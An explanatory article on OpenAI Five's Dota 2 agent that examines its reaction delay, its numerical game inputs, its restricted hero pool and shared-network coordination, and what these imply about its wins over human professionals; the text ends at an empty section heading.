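# OpenAI Five in Dota 2: its reaction-time limits, its restricted game, and what its wins showed

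## What were OpenAI Five and its version of Dota 2?

OpenAI Five was a set of neural networks that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in California, trained the system over ten months, and on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), which OpenAI first published in December 2019, gives the fullest account of the system. OpenAI Five reacted with a delay, it could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written code made some of its decisions, such as what to buy. How much its wins show about its abilities depends on which advantages these limits removed and which they left in place.

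### The game

Valve, an American games company, released Dota 2 in 2013. Between then and 2019, an average of 500,000 to a million people were playing the game at any one time. The prize pool of its 2019 world championship, The International, exceeded $35 million.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players start from bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's ancient. A typical game takes about 45 minutes. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with abilities no other hero has. For example, one hero shoots from far away, and another freezes enemies in place.

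Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and towers guard each lane. A team has to break through the towers before it can damage the ancient, according to Cultured Vultures' *Where to Start with DOTA 2*. Both bases keep sending small computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, down the lanes, where they attack any enemy unit or building they meet.

Creeps are also the main source of income. The hero who lands the killing blow on an enemy creep (a "last hit") earns gold, which buys items that make the hero stronger. Nearby heroes gain experience, which raises their level and improves their abilities. A player can also kill a weakened creep on their own side, which esports.gg's *Dota 2 beginner tips* describes as "denying" the opponent its gold and experience. Each reward is small, but the advantages compound. Berner and colleagues note that a hero who struggles to kill one weak creep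 early can often kill many with a single stroke by the end, so a modest lead in the first ten minutes can decide fights much later.

Players buy items from a shop, and a courier, a unit that cannot fight, carries them to the heroes so that they do not have to walk back. A hero who dies loses some gold and returns to the base after a wait, which is longer for higher-level heroes. A player with enough gold can skip the wait by paying for a "buyback". Buybacks matter a great deal late in a game, because a long absence leaves four heroes to defend against five.

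Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings, and fog hides the rest. Players extend their view by planting wards, small objects that reveal the area around them. An enemy who disappears from a lane may have gone back to base to heal or may be on the way to ambush someone, and good players guess which and act on it. The lair of Roshan, a powerful monster who belongs to neither team, is worth watching because killing him gives the Aegis, an item that brings its holder back to life once.

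Team fights, in which most or all of the ten heroes take part, decide much of the game. The outcome of a fight depends on where each hero stands, whom each team attacks first, and which abilities are ready, since a strong ability may need a minute or more to recharge. The winners then attack a tower, Roshan or the ancient itself while few opponents can stop them.

Before the game begins, the teams take turns picking their heroes in the draft. Some heroes work well together and some are strong against others, so the draft can greatly raise or lower a team's chances of winning.

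### The agent

OpenAI trained its agent by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. The program learns a policy, a function that takes everything it has observed so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. OpenAI Five's policy was a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next. It had about 159 million adjustable parameters, 84 per cent of them in a single memory layer.

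Five copies of this network, with identical parameters, controlled the five heroes. Each copy kept its own memory and received an extra input identifying its hero. Otherwise the copies received nearly the same data, because teammates in Dota 2 share what they see. When OpenAI (2018) announced the system in June, it reported no explicit communication channel between the copies. In the final design, however, Berner and colleagues pooled a quarter of each copy's processed input across the team, so that the few details specific to one hero could reach the other four copies.

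Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second. The agent observed the game and chose an action on every fourth frame, an interval of 133 milliseconds that Berner and colleagues call a timestep. This comes to roughly 20,000 decisions per hero in a 45-minute game, which they compare with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go.

The agent learned by self-play. The latest version played against itself in 80 per cent of training games and against older versions in the other 20 per cent. The older versions were included because an agent that plays only against its latest version can forget how to beat other opponents. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that the heroes wandered aimlessly at first, collected gold and contested the lanes after several hours, and consistently used basic human strategies after several days.

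OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Alongside the policy, the network learns to estimate how much reward to expect from a situation. PPO makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the estimate and less probable when it turns out worse. It also discourages large changes. With the setting OpenAI used, once an action's probability has moved 20 per cent from its value in the games that supplied the data, the update gains nothing by pushing it further in the same direction. This helps keep one lucky or unlucky batch of games from spoiling a policy that took months to learn.

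Berner and colleagues treat OpenAI Five as one training run, from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, with about 180 days of actual training. OpenAI (2019) estimated that it gathered around 45,000 years of Dota experience. Valve kept changing the game and the engineers kept adding to the agent, so more than twenty times they transferred the learned parameters to a modified network or a new version of the game and continued training. The name "OpenAI Five" therefore covers agents of very different strength. The version that beat OG won 99.9 per cent of its games against the August 2018 version, though OpenAI adds that the test favoured the newer agent because it had trained on the version of the game being used.

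### From 2017 to 2019

The project began with a simpler one-against-one game, in which a player wins by getting two kills or destroying a tower (Synced, 2018). On 11 August 2017 an OpenAI program beat the professional player Dendi 2–0. By June 2018, before the long training run began, a five-hero system was beating amateur teams. On 5 August 2018, at a public event OpenAI named the Benchmark, the agent won two games against a team of mostly current or former professionals and lost a third in which the audience had picked its heroes (OpenAI, 2018). It then lost both its games at The International, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming on 22 August and a group of Chinese stars on 23 August. It beat OG on 13 April 2019. From 18 to 21 April anyone could challenge the agent online in the OpenAI Five Arena, where it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 competitive games. This figure includes games that the human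 side abandoned, which were counted as wins for the agent.

### Strategy, coordination and precision

A team can win at Dota 2 through quite different skills. One is strategy, which means making choices whose benefit comes minutes later, such as which part of the map to contest or when to avoid a fight. In an example from OpenAI's 2018 announcement, OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own "safe lane", where a team's heroes can most easily collect gold under the protection of their towers, to control the opponent's. This moved the fighting to ground that the opponent found harder to defend. A team that gives up a lane loses gold immediately and benefits only later, if at all. Blitz, a former professional who commented on and played in several of the matches, said he had learned this strategy only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it.

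Coordination means several heroes acting together on the same target or aim at the right moment. The usual example is an ambush, or "gank". A healthy hero can often escape from one attacker, but it has much less chance against three who arrive together if one stuns it and the other two strike before the stun wears off. If the three arrive a few seconds apart, the target may get away or kill the first of them. OpenAI reported that its agent set up successful ganks against players who had strayed too far forward.

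Precision means carrying out a chosen action at the right instant and on the right target. Last hits require it constantly, because the player must strike when one more hit will kill the creep and before an opponent denies it. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that, in the one-against-one game, a program with hand-written rules collected 70 last hits in ten minutes with no opponent in the lane. The learned agent was on course for about 97 out of a possible 101. OpenAI extrapolated this figure because the agent won by destroying the tower before the ten minutes were up.

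The ability to act on an exact frame is of little use to an agent that has not learned which frame to pick. OpenAI described such timing as trivial for OpenAI Five, but Blitz, who watched the test matches in 2018, put the agent's last-hitting at around the median for Dota players.

The result of a game does not show which of these skills won it. Suppose that OpenAI Five kills an enemy hero beside a tower and then takes the tower. It may have won the fight because it had decided two minutes earlier to contest that side of the map, when its opponents were elsewhere. Three of its heroes, each an ordinary fighter, may have converged at exactly the right time, or one stun may have landed a tenth of a second before a human could have answered it. The scoreboard would be the same in each case. Because gold compounds, a lead that began with precise last-hitting can also look like superior planning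 half an hour later, when richer heroes can go wherever they like on the map.

OpenAI Five received rewards for winning and for intermediate gains such as gold and towers, and the size of the reward did not depend on how it achieved them. If a clever plan and quick execution earned the same reward, PPO reinforced both equally.

In self-play training, both teams had the same reaction delay, so neither could win simply by being faster. Speed could still help explain the agent's success, because a style of fighting that works between two equally quick teams may overwhelm a slower one. An agent could learn to rely on such a style without ever being rewarded for being faster than its opponent.

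Watching OpenAI Five play does not show which of its abilities explain its wins. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the intentions of such an agent are often hard to infer. A hero who attacks a tower may be following a plan to destroy it or just doing the most damage available in the next few seconds. Journalists interpreted the June 2018 results differently. MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed humans in a complex computer game* (2018) presented them as a success for collaboration and teamwork, whereas HotHardware's headline, *OpenAI Bots Are Decimating Human Players With Ninja-Like Precision In Dota 2*, credited precision. OpenAI quoted Blitz's impression of "five selfless players that know a good general strategy", which combines coordination and strategy. All of these are impressions of winning play, and none comes from an experiment that changed one ability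 and held the others fixed.

### Limits on timing, on the agent and on the rules

Without such an experiment, the restrictions on OpenAI Five are some of the best evidence available, as long as one distinguishes between restrictions that do different things.

OpenAI Five could act only once per timestep and took 217 milliseconds on average to respond to an event. A delay of this size mainly affects precision. It makes almost no difference to decisions whose benefits take minutes to appear, such as giving up a lane.

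Other differences from human play concerned what the agent could see and do. It received the state of the game as a list of about 16,000 numbers instead of a picture on a screen, which probably helped with precision and coordination. Five copies of one network that receive the same enemy's exact health at the same moment have a good chance of choosing the same target without communicating. Scripts bought the agent's items and steered its courier, so the agent did not make those decisions, some of which a human player would regard as strategic.

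The remaining limits changed the rules for both teams. The most obvious was the small pool of heroes, which left fewer combinations to prepare for, so these limits affected strategy most directly. They may not have affected both teams equally, because the agent had trained in the restricted game, while its professional opponents had developed their habits and plans in the full one.

The rules also changed between events, so the results come from different versions of the game. In the internal matches of 6 June 2018, both teams had to play the same five heroes. At the Benchmark two months later, they could draft heroes, but each hero still had its own courier. By The International, each team had a single courier that the enemy could kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) described this change as removing the last major restriction separating the game from what most professionals consider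 real Dota. For the match against OG the following April, OpenAI announced rules similar to those of The International.

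## How fast could OpenAI Five react, and where did the delay come from?

OpenAI gave four reaction times for its Dota 2 agents over two years. The one-against-one bot of 2017 reacted in 67 milliseconds, and the five-hero system of June 2018 reacted in 80. In July 2018 OpenAI announced a delay of 200 milliseconds, and Berner and colleagues reported an average of 217 for the final system. Most of the increase probably came from a change that saved computing power. Even at 217 milliseconds, the agent probably reacted faster than a person does in the middle of a game.

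### Counting the frames

The June 2018 figure is the easiest to reconstruct because Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, worked it out in an interview for The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*. He compared observing only every fourth frame to "playing with your eyes closed and opening them every four frames".

The agent observed every fourth frame, so if an enemy hero stepped out of the fog, the agent saw it 0, 1, 2 or 3 frames later. Each wait was equally likely, so the average was 1.5 frames. The agent could act on the frame after its observation, so its response came 1 to 4 frames after the event, or 2.5 frames (83 milliseconds) on average. Brockman rounded the length of a frame down to 33 milliseconds and got 82.5, and OpenAI published 80.

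The same reasoning gives a general formula. If an agent observes every *k* frames, and the system holds back each action by a further *d* frames, then:

average delay in frames = (*k* − 1)/2 + 1 + *d*

Both the June 2018 system and the final one observed the game every four frames (*k* = 4), but the delay between observation and action (*d*) rose from 0 to 4 frames. According to Berner and colleagues, the engine in the final system ran four more frames while the network computed its action, so the action took effect only at the next observation. A response therefore came 5 to 8 frames after an event, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 6.5 frames (217 milliseconds).

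| System | Published reaction time | Frames between an event and the first possible response |
|---|---|---|
| One-against-one bot, 2017 | 67 ms | No range published; an average of 2 fits |
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 | 80 ms | 1 to 4, average 2.5 |
| OpenAI Five, July 2018 | 200 ms | No range published; probably 5 to 8 |
| OpenAI Five, final system | 217 ms on average | 5 to 8, average 6.5 |

OpenAI did not explain why the 2017 bot's reaction time was 67 milliseconds, which is exactly two frames. The formula gives two frames for an agent that observes every third frame and acts without further delay, but a fixed delay of two frames would explain the figure equally well.

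The July 2018 change also has to be partly inferred. The averages for June 2018 and for the final system differ by four frames, exactly one timestep. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI began letting the engine run on that summer and rounded the resulting 217 milliseconds to 200, as it had rounded 83 to 80. A constant offset could not give an average of exactly 200, because the engine works in whole frames and the agent observed every fourth one. Three extra frames give 183 milliseconds and four give 217. Berner and colleagues' list of major changes to the agent and its environment from 30 June 2018 onwards includes new items, a single courier and a larger memory layer, but no change to the reaction time. The list omits minor changes, so OpenAI may have adjusted the reaction time later.

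If this explanation is right, the agent that beat OG in April 2019 reacted no more slowly than the one that had played in public in August 2018. Irpan (2019), in a blog post about the OG match, thought its reactions looked "more believable", but he was not sure whether OpenAI had added extra delay. His impression may have come from other changes in how the agent played, which is a reason not to judge reaction time by eye. He suggested that the agent still took in information at the same speed but had a fixed delay between deciding on an action and carrying it out. This was close to correct. The delay was fixed, but the network was still computing its decision during that time.

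### Why the engine did not wait

Two design choices produced the delay. Berner and colleagues had the agent act on every fourth frame both to run games faster and to bring its reactions closer to human ones. The only reason they give for the extra timestep is that it saved computing power.

That saving came from running the game engine and the neural network on separate groups of machines during training. At each timestep, the game machines sent observations to the network machines, which processed them in batches of about 60 and returned the chosen actions. If the engine had waited for every reply, each game would have stopped about 20,000 times. Letting the engine run without waiting kept both groups busy. Berner and colleagues estimate that each group accounted for about 30 per cent of the cost of training, so idle time in either would have been expensive.

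The engine always applied an action one timestep after the observation, and a timestep is an amount of game time, so a faster computer would not have made the agent react sooner. In a live match, the network had 133 milliseconds to compute each action. Training games ran at about half normal speed, which gave it roughly a quarter of a second of real time, but the delay was still 5 to 8 frames of game time.

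The hardware for a live match was modest. In an April 2019 question-and-answer session on Reddit, an OpenAI team member writing as mpetrov estimated that about 16 physical processor cores could run both the game and the agent. He wrote that using a graphics processor for each game would have been slightly faster but "insanely expensive" by comparison.

In July 2018, OpenAI described the new 200-millisecond delay as "much closer to human level". This was true, but nothing in the published account indicates that OpenAI measured how fast professionals react and slowed the agent to match. If the extra timestep is what changed in July, the length of the delay was set by the length of a timestep, which is four frames.

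With each action, the network also produced a "delay" output, a number from 0 to 3 that set which of the next four frames the action would occur on. A value of 0 meant immediately, and 3 meant the last frame before the next observation. This let the agent time an action to an exact frame, but it could not make the agent respond sooner than the 5 to 8 frames allowed.

Berner and colleagues report that the network did not learn to use this output and that acting at the start of each timestep worked better. In practice, the agent's actions were therefore spaced at multiples of 133 milliseconds. OpenAI had earlier remarked that frame-perfect timing was trivial for the agent, but training did not produce such timing even though the system allowed it. When a creep was about to die, the agent could pick the best timestep for the blow, while a skilled human watching closely could in principle hit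 a frame in between.

### How many actions it took

The extra timestep lengthened OpenAI Five's reaction time by delaying every action, but it did not reduce how many actions the agent could take, because the engine prepared the next observation while the network was still processing the last one. The agent observed the game 7.5 times a second, so each hero could take at most 450 actions a minute.

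In June 2018, OpenAI reported that the agent averaged 150 to 170 actions a minute, or one every 0.35 to 0.4 seconds, which is a little over a third of that maximum. The agent had little reason to act more often, since a hero ordered to walk somewhere keeps walking until it arrives or receives another order.

When the one-against-one bot beat Dendi in August 2017, OpenAI stressed that its actions per minute were comparable to those of an average human player, and added that in Dota the number of actions correlates only weakly with skill. OpenAI repeated the comparison in a longer account a few days later but did not give a reaction time. The 67-millisecond figure appeared ten months later. A bot can react several times faster than a person and still have an ordinary action rate if it has few occasions to act.

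Berner and colleagues treat reaction time as the key measure of dexterity in Dota 2 because a player mostly controls one hero, so the timing of a particular action matters more than the number of actions per minute. They contrast this with strategy games such as StarCraft, in which a player directs many units and needs many actions a minute to keep them all occupied.

### Compared with human players

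Berner and colleagues compared OpenAI Five's reaction time of 217 milliseconds with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds. On these numbers, the agent was faster by 33 milliseconds, or one frame. The human figure comes from a study by Jain and colleagues (2015) of visual and auditory reaction times in first-year medical students.

Medical students are an odd comparison for the world champions, since professionals may well react faster. The Register (2018) reported that professionals practise for hours to improve their reaction times, but Berner and colleagues write that reliable data on Dota 2 professionals are hard to find. The size of the agent's advantage over OG is therefore unknown, even in a simple test.

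A Dota game is much harder than such a test. Psychologists distinguish between simple reactions, in which a person gives one prepared response to one expected signal, and choice reactions, in which different signals call for different responses. A simple reaction typically takes about 250 milliseconds. Choice reactions take longer, and they generally slow down further as the number of alternatives grows, a pattern called Hick's law.

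In a team fight, a player faces five enemy heroes with about four abilities each, so any of roughly twenty spells may come next, along with the effects of items. In the games against OG, OpenAI Five's heroes had on average 8.1 kinds of action available, many of which also needed a target. A human with a similar range of actions has to notice and recognise the spell, choose a response and press a key, and may have to aim the mouse as well. Unlike a participant in a laboratory, who knows where to look, a Dota player may be checking another part of the map when the spell begins. Berner and colleagues accept that 250 milliseconds probably understates human reaction time during a game.

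The agent's reaction time did not vary in this way. The network carried out the same computation at every timestep, whether the hero had two options or twenty, and the chosen action always took effect one timestep later. The delay varied only with where in the four-frame cycle the event fell, which kept it between 167 and 267 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 37. The agent did not tire or lose attention, so these limits stayed the same throughout a game. A person with the same average would sometimes react in less than 167 milliseconds and sometimes take much longer than 267.

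The comparison may also understate the agent's delay. The human figure measures how long people actually took to respond, while the 217 milliseconds are a calculation of the earliest the agent could respond, averaged over the four possible positions of the event. The agent may often have responded later, for example because it needed several observations before it treated a movement as a threat. A short delay also didn't help when the agent had not learned how to respond. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, a report on the Benchmark of August 2018, describes a human player trapping one of the agent's heroes behind a wall of rock, where the hero stood until it died.

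The reaction times for both humans and the agent apply to unexpected events. When an event is predictable, a player can start acting before it happens. For example, a creep under steady attack loses health at a fairly regular rate, and the network's input included each unit's health over the last 16 timesteps, about two seconds. The network also trained with the delay in place, so self-play rewarded actions that still suited the situation one timestep later. An agent can learn to allow for a constant delay this way. People do the same when they aim ahead of a moving target, although they must also allow for their own variability.

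The delay applied to each hero separately, but human teams also lose time when they have to agree on something. If three enemies appear beside a tower, one player has to see them and tell the others, and the team then has to decide whether to fight. OpenAI Five's five copies received the new observation together, so all five heroes could respond within 267 milliseconds without any discussion. Fogged, who played against the agent at the Benchmark, told PC Gamer that many teams would stop to consider whether they were stronger, while the agent would just start attacking. The longer delay hardly reduced this advantage, since a tenth of a second is small compared with the time five people need to decide.

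### An enemy who appears and casts a stun

In the Reddit session that nadipity opened, a player called Decency gave the example of Lion, a hero who can stun opponents. Lion uses an item to jump instantly to his target and immediately starts casting the stun. The target can escape by activating Black King Bar, an item that protects its holder from most spells for a few seconds. Decency put the stun's casting time, the interval between starting the spell and releasing it, at 0.3 seconds.

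That interval is nine frames. Suppose Lion lands and starts casting on frame 0, so the spell leaves his hands on frame 9. The final version of OpenAI Five could activate Black King Bar on frame 5, 6, 7 or 8, with one to four frames to spare. If it had learned the right response and the item was ready, it could counter this attack every time.

A person who reacted in 250 milliseconds would have 50 to spare, but that figure assumes a prepared response to a single signal. If recognising Lion and choosing Black King Bar took only another 100 milliseconds, the player would respond at 350 milliseconds, after the stun had landed. Even a player who reacted in time nine times out of ten would be stunned on the tenth, and one stun in a late team fight can lose the game. Decency objected that human reactions vary and players have to take this into account, whereas an agent whose slowest response is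 faster than the casting time can rely on responding in time.

The result depends on the casting time. Valve changes casting times between versions of the game, and Decency did not say whether 0.3 seconds applied to version 7.21d, which OpenAI and OG played. If casting took 0.2 seconds, or six frames, the agent could respond in time only when Lion landed just before an observation. If it took half a second, an alert human would often respond in time too. The agent's advantage was greatest for events that left a little more than 267 milliseconds to respond, because it could respond to all of them and people would miss many.

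Human players can also defend themselves by anticipating the attack. If Lion has been missing from the map for some time, a careful player may stay behind a teammate or activate Black King Bar as soon as the fight begins. This takes judgement, and the player gives up ground or uses the item on an attack that may never come. A player who can always respond in time can stand further forward and save the item. A difference of a tenth of a second may therefore influence where heroes stand and which fights they accept, and spectators would probably see the result as confidence or good positioning.

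### Did the longer delay change how it played?

When OpenAI announced the 200-millisecond delay, it wrote that it had seen no evidence of changes in gameplay, because the agent's strength came "more from teamwork and coordination than reflexes". In the announcement, OpenAI gave no data for this and did not explain how it had looked for changes. Good evidence for the claim would do much to settle how far the agent's wins depended on speed.

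The agent's results that summer are consistent with the claim. It went from beating amateur and semi-professional teams with a delay of 80 milliseconds to winning the Benchmark with a delay of 200, so the longer delay evidently did not stop it from improving. But OpenAI had changed much else in the meantime. In its report on the Benchmark, OpenAI wrote that the parameters of that version had been training since 9 June, through six major revisions of the system. It also estimated that the August version had used 35 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 11 for the June version. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day.) The gains from these changes could easily have hidden a loss of strength from slower reactions.

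In the later paper, Berner and colleagues tested the effects of the amount of data in each training update, the age of that data, the number of heroes and the sharing of rewards, among other things, but they did not vary the reaction delay. They explain that full-size training runs were too expensive to repeat with different settings, so they made most of these comparisons over about a week of training at a much smaller scale. They could have tested the delay in the same way, though the results might not have held for an agent as strong as the final one.

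Such a test would also have needed the right opponents, since self-play gives both sides the same delay. OpenAI would have had to play an agent trained at 80 milliseconds against one trained at 200, or play each against equally skilled human teams, with everything else unchanged. Researchers have run similar delay experiments on other game agents.

Even if OpenAI's observation was correct, its explanation would not follow. The agent could answer Lion's stun on frames 1 to 4 with an 80-millisecond delay and on frames 5 to 8 with the longer one. Both are before frame 9, so the outcome would be the same. Reflexes could still have decided the encounter, because a human opponent might need until frame 10 or 11. To learn how much the agent depended on its speed, OpenAI would have had to slow it further, until it missed the responses that people miss. At 200 milliseconds, it may still have been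 fast enough to make almost all of them.

Opponents' impressions do not establish how fast the agent reacted either. MoonMeander, another of the human players at the Benchmark, told PC Gamer before the match that beating the agent mechanically was impossible. Afterwards he described being about to kill the agent's Lion when a courier arrived with a healing item, which Lion used instantly. "No way a human could have done that", he said. The agent already had its longer delay by then, so the reaction that looked instant to him probably took around 200 milliseconds.

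The rescue may not have been a reaction to danger. In the Reddit session, nadipity explained that when the courier brought an item a hero did not want, the hero often used it straight away, especially if the hero had no room to carry it. This described the 2019 agent, but if the agent had a similar habit the previous summer, it would have made the same rescue by luck. Another participant, Korvacs, argued that the fairness of the reaction times was irrelevant to OpenAI's goals because the project was meant to develop learning methods, not to build an opponent with human limits. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not show how much of the agent's success against people came from its speed.

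## What could it see and do that human players could not?

OpenAI Five received the game as a list of exact numbers, not as a picture, and it picked its targets from that list instead of pointing at them with a mouse. OpenAI did not believe these differences biased its matches much. Several critics disagreed, and OpenAI never published an experiment that would show who was right.

### The input

Berner and colleagues counted 14,534 numerical or yes-or-no values in each hero's input, and 1,200 more that stood for categories, such as the name of an item. Most described units. The input had room for 189 units: five heroes, 30 creeps, 21 buildings, 30 wards and a courier for each team, plus 15 neutral creatures. If more creeps were visible than would fit, the input included the ones closest to the agent's heroes.

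The agent received each unit's exact position, facing direction, speed, attack damage and health. For heroes, it also received other details, including their mana (the energy that spells use up), the time until each ability was ready again, and data on 16 item slots per hero, so every observation covered 160 item slots across the game's ten heroes.

The input also included values the network would otherwise have had to calculate, such as the distance from the hero to every other unit and the time before an incoming projectile would hit. A few values, such as the time since a unit last attacked, do not appear anywhere in the game, so hand-written code estimated them from what was visible.

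A human player can find out most of this, but only a little at a time. The screen shows one part of the map, and the player has to move the camera to see another. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a paper on whether people and AI systems can compete fairly at games, points out that a person would have to click on units one by one to read the values that the agent received together. If checking one enemy's items takes half a second, checking all five takes two and a half seconds, during which the agent receives 18 complete updates and the player is not fighting.

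The agent could see every part of the map visible to its team at once, but not the whole map, despite what The Register wrote. Its input left out units hidden by fog, except for the last known values for enemy heroes. OpenAI originally collected the data through Valve's bot interface, a set of commands for writing computer-controlled players, which does not reveal anything in the fog. This was rather slow, so the final system used a faster method that OpenAI developed with Valve.

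Exact numbers help most when a decision depends on a narrow margin. If a hero has 200 health and each blow from an opponent removes 70, the hero will survive two blows and die on the third, so it can safely stay for one more attack if it leaves before the third lands. The agent received all the figures needed to work this out, while a person would have to judge it from experience and a shrinking health bar. Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019) made a similar point about the time an enemy hero needs to cover a given distance, which people can only estimate.

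The agent received the game state as numbers, which may partly explain a difference Berner and colleagues noticed in its play. People are often cautious when their hero is low on health, but the agent seemed to judge very finely when an attack was worth the risk. Training must have contributed too, because the agent could not read directly from the numbers whether an enemy was about to run away or call for help.

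### Choosing a target without aiming

At each timestep, the network chose an action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell. If the action needed a target unit, the network chose one of the 189 units in its input, and the game engine applied the action to that unit.

A person who wants to stun Lion has to press a key, move the cursor onto him and click, often while he is moving through a crowd. They may hit the creep beside him by mistake. OpenAI Five could still choose the wrong enemy, but it selected a unit instead of a point on the screen, so if it chose Lion, the order went to Lion even while he was moving.

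Hand-written filters also removed many actions that could not work, such as casting a spell that was still recharging. The system supported up to 30 kinds of action, four delay settings, 189 units and 81 positions, for a total of 1,837,080 combinations. Most of these made no sense at any given moment. In the two games against OG, the average number of valid choices ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero.

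The agent was less exact when it had to choose a point on the ground. A person can click on any point on the screen, but the agent could pick only from a 9 by 9 grid of points centred on its own hero or on another unit. The grid worked well for aiming a spell directly at an enemy, since the agent could centre it on that enemy and choose the middle point, but it was more limiting for movement. If the points were evenly spaced, a hero could set off in only 48 directions, with gaps of up to 14 degrees between them. The best available direction could therefore be wrong by 7 degrees, which would put the hero off course by about an eighth of the distance it walked.

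Errors in walking mattered little because the agent could give a new order at the next timestep, but a badly placed spell was harder to correct. Berner and colleagues report that the agent had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, the hero Earthshaker's spell that raises a long ridge of rock. A good Fissure cuts off an enemy's escape without trapping a teammate, so small changes in its angle can matter a lot. Earthshaker did worse than other heroes in training, and the agent gave him a low value in the draft, contrary to typical human opinion.

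The coarse grid may have caused this trouble, but Berner and colleagues do not say so. The input could also have been responsible. The agent received the nearby terrain as a 14 by 14 grid, with each square marked as passable or blocked. A narrow gap beside the ridge, which a person can easily see, may have been hard to recognise from such a map.

### Five copies of one network

Human teammates each have their own screen and decide for themselves where to look. The five copies of OpenAI Five's network all received the same inputs except for details specific to each hero, such as its distance from each unit, the terrain around it and its previous action.

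The pooling step in the final design let the copies exchange some of these details. Each copy first converted its observations into a long list of numbers. In the first quarter of the list, the system took the largest of the five copies' numbers at each position and gave it to all of them. For example, if the copies had 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 in the same position, all five would continue with 0.9. Each copy kept its own numbers for the rest of the list.

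Berner and colleagues did not test whether this helped. They write that the hero-specific inputs may have been unnecessary, in which case the pooling step would have added little.

OpenAI said in June 2018 that its system had no explicit communication channel, and news reports repeated this. Rock Paper Shotgun's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots sets their sights on the big leagues* explained that each bot acted on what it could observe of its teammates, but added that the bots could observe them far more actively than any person.

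OpenAI's statement does not fit the final design well. The pooling step directly connected the networks, although it carried processed observations rather than messages about what to do next. Each copy's input included its previous action and the unit it had targeted, so pooling could in principle have passed the target of a teammate's latest attack to the other four. It could not directly pass on a plan stored in one copy's memory, because it came before the memory layer.

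The statement may still have been accurate when OpenAI made it. The network OpenAI described in June had a memory layer of 1,024 units, while the one it started training on 30 June had 2,048. OpenAI had therefore redesigned at least part of the network, and it may have added the pooling step at the same time, though Berner and colleagues do not give a date for that step.

### Agreeing on a target

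Suppose an enemy hero, Sniper, has 950 health, and the five heroes fighting him can do 300, 250, 200, 150 and 100 damage in the next second, or 1,000 in total. Sniper dies if all five attack him, but if even the weakest attacks someone else, he survives and keeps shooting.

| Step | Five people | Five copies of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Find a vulnerable enemy | Each player looks at the screen or clicks on enemies | All five receive every visible enemy's health together |
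| Suggest a target | One player calls out "Sniper" | No such step |
| Agree | The others hear the call and accept it or object | No such step |
| Find the target | Each player looks for Sniper on the screen | Sniper is already in the input |
| Select the target | Each player moves the cursor and clicks | Each copy chooses Sniper from the list of units |
| Attack | Each hero has to be in range with an attack ready | The same |

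The members of an experienced team may all know that Sniper is the most important target and attack him without discussing it, which saves time. But they still have to find him and click on him, and one of them may be looking elsewhere when he comes into range.

The five copies of the network did not always choose the same target. One hero might be too far away to reach Sniper, and each copy had its own memory of the game. Each copy also chose its action at random, according to the network's probabilities. If each copy had a 90 per cent chance of choosing Sniper, all five would choose him only 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). At 99 per cent, they would all choose him 95 per cent of the time.

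The same arithmetic applies to five people who choose independently. The copies had an advantage because they used nearly the same information and evaluated it in the same way, so when one strongly favoured a target, the others usually would too. Five people can each be confident and still choose different targets because each has seen a different part of the fight.

Such similar judgement can also be a drawback. If two heroes stun the same enemy at the same moment, much of the second stun is wasted. The copies chose their actions simultaneously, so neither could wait to see what the other did. To avoid the overlap, they had to rely on the few inputs that differed between them, especially the one identifying the hero. For example, training might make Lion more likely to cast his stun first and another hero more likely to wait.

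OpenAI Five could cooperate to some extent with a player who did not share its network. According to the World Economic Forum's *These five algorithms worked together to beat humans at a video game* (2018), the agent's heroes kept cooperating when a human player took over one of the five. In April 2019, OpenAI reported "a rudimentary ability to be a teammate with humans", although it had trained the agent only to beat other bots. Neither account includes a measure of how much weaker the mixed teams were, so the benefit of having five copies of the same network remains unknown.

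Brockman gave MIT Technology Review a different explanation for the teamwork. He said coordination could emerge "very naturally out of the incentives", since training rewarded the heroes for the team's success as well as their own. This is compatible with the advantages of using identical copies, because shared information made it easier for the heroes to act on their shared incentive to attack Sniper together.

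### The "cheating" observations and the missing ones

Berner and colleagues list the removal of "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018 among their changes to the agent. They put the word in quotation marks themselves and do not explain what these observations were. The agent may have been receiving exact values for things that the final version only estimated, such as when a unit last attacked.

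Two months earlier, OpenAI had written that its agent had the same information as humans. The removal suggests that this was not quite true, or at least that someone at OpenAI later had doubts about some of the inputs. The agent presumably still had these observations at the Benchmark and on 9 August, when it lost a private series to the professional team Team Secret by two games to one.

The results do not show how much the observations had helped. The agent lost at The International a few days after OpenAI removed them, but it faced strong opponents there, and OpenAI had switched to a single courier on the same day as the removal. The agent beat OG eight months later without the observations, so they cannot explain that win.

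People also had information that the agent lacked. Until shortly before the June 2018 announcement, the agent's input did not show Shrapnel, an area where projectiles rain down on enemies, though human players could see it on the screen. OpenAI found that the agent learned to leave the area, because it could see its health falling, but did not learn to avoid entering it.

OpenAI later filled other gaps in the agent's information. It added the timing of Roshan's return on 3 October 2018, timers for neutral creeps and for runes (power-ups that appear on the map) on 24 October, and information about lines of sight on 14 December. In January 2019 it improved the data on spells that affect an area. The August 2018 agent therefore played without some facts that a professional would routinely use. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that even the final version lacked "small pieces of information"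 available to people.

### Was it fair to read the game's data?

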